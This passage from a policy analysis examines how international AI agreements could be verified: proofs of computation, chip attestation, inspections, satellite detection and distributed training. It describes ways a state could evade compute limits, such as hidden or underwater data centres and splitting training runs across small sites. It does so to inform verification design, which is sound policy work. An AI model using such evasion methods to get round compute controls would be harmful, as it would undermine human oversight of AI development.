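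The assumption in the second step is probably generous. A company can convert a finished model to whole numbers once and accept a small loss of accuracy. For a training run, it would have to train entirely in whole numbers or prove how the chips rounded every result. Committing to new weights after every step would add little to the total. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to a model, so even three million commitments would add only about 0.1%.

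The verifier could also ask for proofs of randomly chosen segments, as it would with reruns. On the same assumption, proving 0.3% of the run would cost 22–28% as much as the training, which is expensive but conceivable. However, a single false transition between two segments would probably still go undetected.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper kind of sampling. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and a secret description of the training procedure. During training, the chips fingerprint selected intermediate results. Once those records are final, an auditor picks a step at random. The developer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the results follow from the committed ones, including how the chips rounded them. The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, mostly to make the run exactly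 repeatable.

They think a working prototype is about three years away and list thirteen unsolved problems. So far they have estimated the cost of only the simplest case. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Much of the work at leading companies involves at least one of these.

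The design also needs a device on the cables between the machines, because otherwise all the evidence would come from the developer. A dishonest developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place, while its chips did something else. In the most secure version, the auditor owns the device and installs it inside the data centre. Somebody would also have to check on site that nobody had bypassed it.

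### What even a perfect proof leaves open

A proof shows that a stated computation was carried out correctly, but it cannot rule out other computations. As Song points out, it shows that the company has a valid record of the computation without showing which chip ran it.

Constantin mentions that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a company's chips were serving approved models. Proofs could confirm that an approved model produced each reply the company declared, but the regulator would still need compute accounting to conclude that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the last step of this accounting, showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation, is difficult with most methods.

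A perfect proof would help little with this. In the earlier example of 10,000 A100 chips, the verifier had confirmed every declared job, yet an owner who understated its chips' utilisation by five percentage points could still run 4.0 × 10²³ unreported operations a month. Replacing the reruns with perfect proofs would not reduce that figure. The proofs also take a lot of computing, so the verifier would have to account for the chips that produce them.

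A proof also cannot make up for a badly chosen rule. Proof that a training run stayed under 10²⁵ FLOP is reassuring only if models trained with less compute are safe. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that verifying totals, such as the compute used for a model or the share of compute that goes to training, will not be enough. Test scores have a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is so young that many important properties may remain impossible to verify, even if the test is run securely on the right model. A proof that a model failed a biological weapons test would still be valid if the questions revealed little about its abilities, or if the model could have passed after a little fine-tuning.

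People also have to check that the proof system proves what its makers intended. FlashProve exists as a paper, a computer-verified formal protocol, and the program that runs. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the three match, and somebody still has to read the formal statements by hand. Two governments could each do this without exposing secrets, because the code is public.

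### Proofs compared with attested chips

Hardware attestation can answer some of the same questions at a tiny fraction of the cost.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation by the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown or extra computing | 72–94 times ordinary inference for FlashProve | Less than 7% for inference on a small model |
| Model it can check | Usually a whole-number version | The model as the company normally runs it |
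| What the verifier sees | The claim and the proof | The signed report, and sometimes the code or data needed to interpret it |
| Whom the verifier must trust | The people who checked the mathematics and software | The chip's maker, and anyone who could have opened the machine |

Attestation is usually the better choice for a company that wants to reassure its customers. The case for it is weaker between rival states, because the prover owns the building where the chips are kept and one side's companies make most of the chips. Even a government that had stolen the keys from every chip could not forge a sound zero-knowledge proof. Song adds that attestation works only on particular chips with confidential computing, and does not extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

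The two methods could work together. Attested chips could record everything they do with little overhead, and the verifier could ask for a zero-knowledge proof of a few records chosen at random. A forged record would then have to pass a check that does not depend on the chip. This would still not detect chips that kept no records.

### Keys that have to last for years

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these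 standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

They did not name any algorithms, so the consequences for AI verification can only be inferred. Since the recommended remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, the weak methods are probably among those the standards replace, which include the digital signatures that many devices use today. If a chip's signature method were one of the weak ones, in the worst case somebody could calculate the chip's private key from its public key. They could then forge the chip's location and its reports about what software it was running without touching it. A smuggler who now has to steal thousands of keys one by one could use the same calculation for all of them, and no seal or tamper-proof enclosure would reveal it.

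Replacing the keys would be harder for chips than for websites. A manufacturer may build a chip's key, and the code that checks its firmware, permanently into the hardware. If new firmware can add a post-quantum key, the verifier still needs evidence that the new key belongs to the right chip, and a signature from the old key would no longer provide it. Inspectors might have to supervise the change in person. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long chips stay in leading AI work implies that chips made at the end of 2026 would be used for it until 2029 or 2030. An agreement meant to last ten years should therefore require post-quantum keys from the start.

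Some zero-knowledge proofs are more exposed than others. Solberg notes that zkLLM relies on elliptic curves, the mathematics behind many current signatures, while FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions. If the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, somebody might be able to forge zkLLM proofs, but the two newer systems would probably remain sound. Fingerprints also rely on hash functions, so a verifier could protect today's attestation reports by publishing their fingerprints now. If somebody later learned to forge the reports' signatures, the fingerprints would show which reports already existed.

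## How far can limited inspection rights go?

A proof about one data centre cannot show that there isn't a second, and many of the devices that would replace inspectors are years from ready. Until then, governments would have to send people to look. Inspectors could visit data centres that a government has declared, or places where another government suspects a hidden one. Visits to declared sites are fairly easy to limit, but the search for hidden sites is more likely to affect people who have nothing to do with AI.

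### Declared data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could do at a declared data centre. They would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, add up the site's computing power, and look for signs of tampering. If the chips keep activity logs, inspectors could also read those and the records of large training runs.

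Inspectors would learn little about what the machines are computing just by looking at them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which can distinguish civilian from military work by the uranium's enrichment level. A forbidden training run leaves no such physical trace, so inspectors are most useful for answering questions about the hardware, such as how many chips there are, whether anyone has opened them and whether they are switched on.

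Nuclear treaties have relied on similar questions. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile or the weapons on a bomber, or confirmed that the other side had converted or destroyed a weapon system. Wasil and colleagues see these few, highly structured visits as a possible model for data centres. New START expired in early 2026 without a renewal, according to an overview of disarmament by Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment. An earlier treaty, START I, also allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered seals on nuclear material and later checks whether anyone has broken them.

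A quota protects the inspected country from endless visits, but it also makes cheating safer. If a country declared 200 large data centres and broke the rules at one of them, eighteen random visits a year would have a 9% chance of including that one. If it broke the rules at 20, the chance of visiting at least one of them would be about 86%. Inspectors would need seals and cameras to cover the sites they did not visit.

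Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audit Ansari describes would add destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring for active deception, and the researchers who defined it do not think it is feasible yet. So inspectors could start counting chips soon, but might miss a violation by a government that had prepared carefully for their visit.

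Inspections can also be narrow enough to protect trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and recommends visiting only the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether the owner had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. They would have no reason to look at a model's weights or anyone's conversations.

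### Switching the chips off

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, with continuous checks that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the reliable last resort for monitored data centres, because the operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point.

Checking that a machine is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. An owner can hide secret work from a power meter by running its declared work more efficiently, but not if it has declared no work. Even 100 H100s would draw about 100 kilowatts, which would stand out in a building that should need little more than lighting. Seals and cameras could guard against a hidden generator.

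A shutdown is also the most private option, since there is no computing for inspectors to observe. But it hurts the owner and everyone who was using the chips, which gives companies a strong reason to accept more intrusive monitoring instead, so the privacy may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that reliable checks on chip activity would make an agreement more politically acceptable, because permitted work could continue.

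### What a challenge inspection allows

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has detailed rules for inspecting suspected sites. As the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member country, whether or not that country has declared it. Both MIRI's draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would adopt challenge inspections for AI.

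Under the convention's Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, governments should first try to resolve their doubts by exchanging information whenever possible, but they keep the right to demand an inspection. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the detailed rules (both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The accusing government has to identify the site, if possible with a map and coordinates, and explain which rule it suspects the other country of breaking and why. It cannot ask inspectors to search a whole region. The inspectors may not be citizens of either country, but the accuser can send an observer.

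The rules also set a timetable. If the inspectors arrive in the country 12 hours after the government learns which site they want to see, the deadlines for an undeclared site are:

| Hours after the notice | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspectors arrive at the agreed point of entry |
| 24 | The inspected government starts recording which vehicles leave the site |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the edge of the site |
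| 120 | The inspectors get access to the site |

The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the inspected government agrees. Much of the delay before it starts allows time for a dispute over the site's boundary. The inspected government can propose a different boundary, but the new boundary has to include the whole area the accuser asked for.

Once inside, the inspectors have what the convention calls managed access. The inspected government can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings or rooms of their choice. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, and may not keep irrelevant material.

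The inspected government must allow as much access as it can. It may take account of its constitution's rules on property and searches, but it cannot use them to hide a violation. A country can therefore give its courts a role. Australia's law implementing the convention combines managed access with warrants, including warrants by telephone (Australian Government, 2014). Mowshowitz's 2023 reply to the police-state objection also relied on warrants.

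These rules would need some changes for AI. Covering the computers makes sense in a chemical plant, but inspectors go to a data centre to see the computers. Five days is also plenty of time to stop a training run and erase the records. People leaving the site, and their private cars, are exempt from inspection, so an employee could walk out with a finished model on a small storage device.

It would be much harder to remove 10,000 chips and their power and cooling equipment before anyone started watching the exits. A challenge inspection is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on unregistered clusters than a rule about what chips may compute, because enforcing the ban would only require inspectors to find the hardware.

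### A right that nobody has used

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, confirmed this in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). It also reported practical obstacles: 51 of the 193 members had not said where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

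Governments have responded to suspicions in other ways, such as asking the OPCW to carry out special missions in countries including Syria, Iraq and Ukraine. In March 2026, France and other members used a milder procedure, a joint request for clarification, which appears in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Some governments have used force. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing suspected chemical weapons sites.

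The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations. But governments may also avoid requesting one because the request amounts to a public accusation, which would embarrass them if the inspectors found nothing. An AI agreement would probably have the same problem, particularly if the accuser had to reveal how its spies found the site.

The threat does not always work. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the programme was thought to be gone by 2016, but investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In 2025, a new Syrian government promised to cooperate fully.

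Years of inspecting the sites Syria had declared were not enough to expose all of its chemical weapons programme. In March 2026, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved, and that inspectors had visited more than 20 locations in the past year (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). The OPCW (2026) describes a January 2026 visit to a military base that held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons.

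### Finding a site to inspect

A government cannot demand a challenge inspection until it has a site to name. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems:

1. Preventing escape from the control regime, which means making sure that monitored data centres do not break the rules.
2. Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
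3. Detecting hidden capacity, which means finding any existing group of chips large enough for a violation.

As a drastic last resort, governments can prevent escape by shutting down the data centres, and they can keep new chips from reaching unmonitored sites by halting production. They have no such last resort for detecting hidden capacity, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as violations require fewer chips. But if governments keep track of all new chips, they only have to search for hidden ones when the agreement begins.

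Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of their cooling equipment. That many chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but cooling them would require large chillers or a row of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with several towers is suspicious. Much smaller clusters would not stand out in this way, because they can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel.

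The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is rather thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that satellites also probably cannot tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Somebody would still have to visit the site or ask its owner.

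Even if the figure is right, satellites would not be enough to verify some treaties. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft. A government could hide a much smaller cluster from satellites and still break that limit within weeks.

### Why an untraced chip is not a secret site

Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 85% are not necessarily in secret data centres, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities it could confirm from public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, though it often did not know which building they were in.

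Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster would be that large only if one owner had all the missing chips and put them in one place. The data would look the same if a thousand companies had 1,000 chips each.

The estimates are much less reassuring if a data centre's owner deliberately hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. The owner could generate its own electricity to keep the site out of utility records. Wasil and colleagues suggest it could also put the data centre underground or inside a power station, or release the heat into a large body of water. Monitoring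 internet traffic would not help much, because the chips in a training run communicate mostly over the building's internal network.

In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that concealment may raise this number. If it rose to 100,000, a hidden site could do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, in about a month.

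*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme form of concealment, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would need 75 to 100 sealed capsules. Satellites probably could not detect its heat if it were 35 metres deep in open coastal water. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the cluster, usually in the suspected country's own waters.

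Building the cluster would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables it would need. Maintenance would be a problem too. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and many common repairs require someone to handle the equipment. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide a data centre underground, and easier still to hide one in what looks like an ordinary industrial building.

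### People who know about the site

Builders, technicians and engineers will know about a data centre even if satellites cannot see it. Baker and colleagues describe three layers of verification that rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These are the most readily available layers, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images and inspections for hidden clusters lower, as supplements, because a determined government could get around them. But a government that hides a data centre from satellites may need more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

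A whistleblower programme could let employees confidentially see some of what their employer had told the verifier, so they could recognise a lie. They would also meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to stop them reporting. Financial rewards might help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch.

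The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%, compared with 18% for 20 people. A government would also choose people it trusted and keep them under surveillance, so the real chance could be lower. As AI takes over more of the engineering, secret projects may need fewer people, though someone would probably still have to build and repair the data centre.

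Interviews could uncover violations that nobody wants to report, because a group may struggle to tell the same lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance. They do not recommend developing better lie detectors to make the interviews more reliable.

Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected country's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. The drawback is that these agencies keep their other targets and their methods mostly secret.

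### Which methods affect ordinary people?

| Method | Whom it affects | Main risk to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking seals | Owners of declared data centres | Very small if inspectors examine only hardware |
| Switching chips off | Owners and their customers | Loss of AI services |
| Challenge inspection | The owner and staff of one named site | A search of an innocent business |
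| Satellite images | Anyone with a large building | Small, since the images show only the outside |
| Electricity records | Customers of the power company | Monitoring of smaller and smaller users |
| Whistleblower programme | Staff and the people they report | False accusations |
| Staff interviews | People who work in AI or data centres | Pressure to answer, or abuse of lie detectors |
| National intelligence | Potentially anyone | Secret surveillance of people unconnected with AI |

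The police-state objection has little force against inspecting declared data centres. It applies more to searching for hidden ones, especially when the search uses intelligence work, compulsory interviews or electricity records. MIRI's draft also proposes monitoring researchers, which raises the same concern.

How far the search extends depends mainly on the size of the cluster governments are looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, though this estimate is probably too low. Some factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use that much electricity around the clock. Even so, investigators could check these sites one business at a time, with a warrant where necessary, and would have no reason to look at household electricity bills.

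The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on inspectors would help protect the owner of a suspected site, but they apply only after a government has named the site and do not restrict how that government came to suspect it. An AI agreement with the same limits could still encourage governments to search private messages or bulk financial records for signs of a hidden data centre. To protect the public, the agreement would also have to restrict what information governments may collect before they request an inspection.

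## What happens when dangerous AI needs fewer chips?

The clusters that governments would have to find will probably get smaller, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that this would eventually bring ordinary people under surveillance. How soon depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, and estimates range from threefold to a thousandfold a year, partly because some researchers measure the price of using a model and others measure the compute needed to train one.

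### How fast the need for chips is falling

The price of using AI has fallen very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 1/725 of the price. Prices fall fastest just after a score is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that vary more, from about threefold a year on one mathematics contest to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance.

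These prices are poor evidence of how many chips a forbidden training run would need. A company can cut its prices by accepting a smaller profit or buying better chips. It can also cut them by training a small model for much longer than usual, which makes the model cheaper to run but uses more training compute.

Peter Barnett of MIRI cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives an average of nearly 60 but a median of 16. The post says its data leave out some commercial models whose training compute is unknown, which may make the fall look steeper than it was. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier projected that training costs would fall about 1,000-fold over five years, or fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper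 hardware.

Suppose again that a dangerous training run now needs 10,000 H100s for a month. The same run would need fewer chips after:

| Chips needed | If compute falls 3-fold a year | 16-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 | 5.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 8.4 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

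The two faster rates probably overstate the problem during a pause, because they describe how quickly developers matched an ability that somebody else's model already had. If the pause works, nobody will have built a dangerous model to match. But even at the slowest rate, the number of chips needed to build dangerous AI would fall to the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty within six years.

Investigators would have many more places to check with each step down the table. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 100 kilowatts, about enough for 100 H100s. A cluster of that size fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, and millions of medium-sized businesses use as much electricity. Peter Barnett thinks rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough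 to train a dangerous model.

Monitoring might also have to expand suddenly if a dangerous model's weights leaked. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. As models get cheaper to run, more people could use a leaked one. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Peter Barnett wants governments to stop dangerous models from being trained, because controlling their use would be much harder.

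### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also evade a limit on cluster size by splitting one training run among many small sites. In a May 2026 MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman modelled how well this would work. In the model, the developer had up to two years, and each site had at most 16 H100-equivalents and an internet connection of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

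The method, called DiLoCo, reduces how often the sites need to communicate:

1. Every site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a number of steps, typically about 20 in Rahman's examples.
3. It compresses the resulting change in the weights about 150-fold and sends it to the others.
4. The sites average their changes, and each continues from the result.

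Each part of this process wastes some compute, and Rahman multiplies the losses together. Training separately between exchanges wastes about 2–10%, and compression about 1%. Averaging usually wastes the most, because copies trained on different data diverge. It leaves 15–90% of the compute useful, depending on the number of sites and the size of the model. Rahman also adjusts for memory. A small site can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one more than is efficient.

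| Size of the run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute left after splitting the work | Equally good efficient run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in MIRI's draft) | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (threshold in a California law) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

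The first two rows are the most worrying for an agreement with low limits. Thirty-four sites would contain only 544 chips, far fewer than the number whose owners are unknown. The last row is less alarming than it looks, because the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model about as good as an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce, which is about a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. These figures only weakly support Rahman's conclusion that split training could match current leading models. The memory adjustment may be somewhat too harsh, since developers often overtrain models to make them cheaper to run.

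The estimates for small runs are also closer to what people have already done. The largest published DiLoCo run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the limit in MIRI's draft. Rahman took the main loss factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and applied them to runs with up to 250 times as many. Rahman also assumed the developer would have enough good training data and that no site would fall behind.

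Rahman's main recommendation is to change which clusters owners have to register. Existing and proposed rules define a cluster's size by its speed, so an evader can choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty Nvidia A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times as much memory, which allows each site to train a larger model. Rahman would add a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under this rule, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. A government could easily afford that, but it would have to involve more people, any of whom might reveal the project.

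Rahman expects the rule to have little effect on anyone else, because workstations and standard servers with eight H100s would fall below the limit. That could change as chips gain memory. Under MIRI's draft, an owner can have 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips without exceeding the limit, but under the memory rule, an owner with nine would have to register them. Closing the loophole would therefore bring some smaller owners into the system.

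Some more intrusive measures would achieve less. Peter Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic patterns typical of split training, though a skilled evader might avoid detection. Rahman is more pessimistic, because a site could manage with less than 40 megabits a second, when the average American connection can upload at 57, and the developer could encrypt the traffic and vary its timing. Slowing everyone's internet enough to prevent split training would be extremely unpopular. Rahman rejects both measures and instead recommends chip registries with location checks, whistleblower programmes and challenge inspections. The threat of split training is therefore a poor argument for monitoring the public's internet use. However, Rahman rates none of the recommended measures as more than moderately effective against a state.

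### Phones and home computers

Training a leading model on consumer devices would be much harder. Plan A estimated that it would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that even the Chinese government could not link so many in secret. The devices' limited memory is one obstacle, but developers may be able to get around it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes splitting a model's weights among several machines so that none has to hold the whole model.

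The number of consumer devices could grow enough to make secret training easier. Plan A would consider limits once consumer computing power reached twice its present level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom. One option that wouldn't require monitoring device owners is cap-and-trade, in which companies would need tradable permits for ordinary devices but not for devices redesigned so that they can't train AI.

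A cap on devices would not help much if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed to train a model as good as today's best fell threefold a year, then after five years training one would take only 0.02–0.04% of the devices now in use. Somebody might recruit that many through a popular app. To keep the required share as high as it is today, governments would have to cut the number of capable devices more than 200-fold.

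### Watching research

Governments could instead try to slow the research that makes it possible to train AI with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help them check whether researchers are obeying such limits, or make violations less likely. The paper leaves open which research an agreement should ban.

This research can be harder to find than a large training run. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett examined the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft would leave clusters twice that size unregistered and would start monitoring training runs at ten times that compute. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as 8 H100-equivalents.

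The other half needed more compute. Researchers also need bigger clusters to find out which ideas are useful, because many that work in small experiments fail in large models. Monitoring large clusters would therefore slow research somewhat, even if governments never found the small ones.

Scher groups the mechanisms by what they target, such as covert projects or declared AI companies. They can also be sorted roughly by how much they intrude on people:

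| What the mechanism involves | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| People volunteer information or learn the rules | Whistleblower channels; signed statements from several employees; researcher education; public statements by leaders that violations are serious |
| Controls on products, tools and technical secrets | Monitoring chip design tools; monitoring chip factories; testing models for unexplained improvements; allowing chips to run only approved models; preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing algorithms and data |
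| Review of an organisation's work | Record-keeping; approval of research plans; review before publication; automated code review; resident auditors; checking training runs for new methods; checking training data; classifying what chips are doing |
| Questioning or watching staff and users | Interviews; employee-monitoring software; secured workplaces; screening AI users' prompts and the answers |
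| Police and intelligence powers | Search warrants; spying on known suspects; searching for unknown suspects; sting operations; polygraphs |

The mechanisms in the first row are cheap and put little pressure on innocent people. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, as well as asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which Scher suggests as a model, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Signed statements are weaker, since a competent cheat could get employees to lie.

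Reviewing an organisation's work exposes more secrets, but mostly affects companies that already know they are under supervision. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher particularly favours inspecting training runs on monitored clusters to look for new methods. A secret group might invent an algorithm on a few hidden chips, but would struggle to use it in a large training run without inspectors finding it. These checks make secret research less useful without anyone having to follow the researchers. They would not help if the group also had a large hidden data centre.

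The mechanisms in the last two rows would strengthen the police-state objection. Employee-monitoring software would record what researchers do on their work computers, and the strictest workplaces would also ban personal devices and log who enters and leaves. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Unlike Baker and colleagues, Scher wants governments to fund research into better lie detection, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

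Screening users' prompts would affect the most people. Software would examine what users ask AI models, and what the models answer, for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so adding a category would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every relevant chip would be much harder. Users might also disguise their requests.

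An agreement that allowed only fairly weak models would not need prompt screening, because the models could not do useful AI research. But Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of this research, perhaps all. Anyone with access to such a system could then violate the agreement.

The number of researchers governments would watch depends on whom they considered capable of advancing AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate, but the number could range from a few thousand, if governments counted only technical staff at leading AI companies, to tens of millions, if they included software engineers and chip company employees.

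Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use some of these mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance and suppressing legitimate research. Even well-meaning governments could harm permitted research by applying the rules badly. Scher considers whistleblower channels low-risk, but says other mechanisms would need to be implemented extremely carefully. Two of the mechanisms Scher favours most, intelligence gathering and monitoring what people do with AI models, are among the most intrusive.

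### Can governments avoid watching more people?

A short pause would avoid most of these problems. In the example of a run that needs 10,000 H100s, six months of progress would reduce the requirement to about 5,800 chips at the slowest rate and 1,300 at the fastest, so the developer would still need a data centre. Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

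The pauses proposed in Plan A and MIRI's draft would last for years or decades, so their supporters cannot rely on the pause being short. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Plan A's pause could continue indefinitely if researchers did not solve the alignment problem.

Limits on research could slow the fall in the number of chips needed. After corresponding with the team behind MIRI's draft treaty, Rahman assumed that the treaty would slow algorithmic improvement from threefold a year to 50% a year. The example run would then need only 16 chips after about 16 years instead of six, and a single chip after about 23 years instead of eight. If the assumption is right, a ten-year agreement could still focus on clusters of more than 100 chips. An agreement lasting several decades would eventually have to be extended to owners of very few chips or be abandoned.

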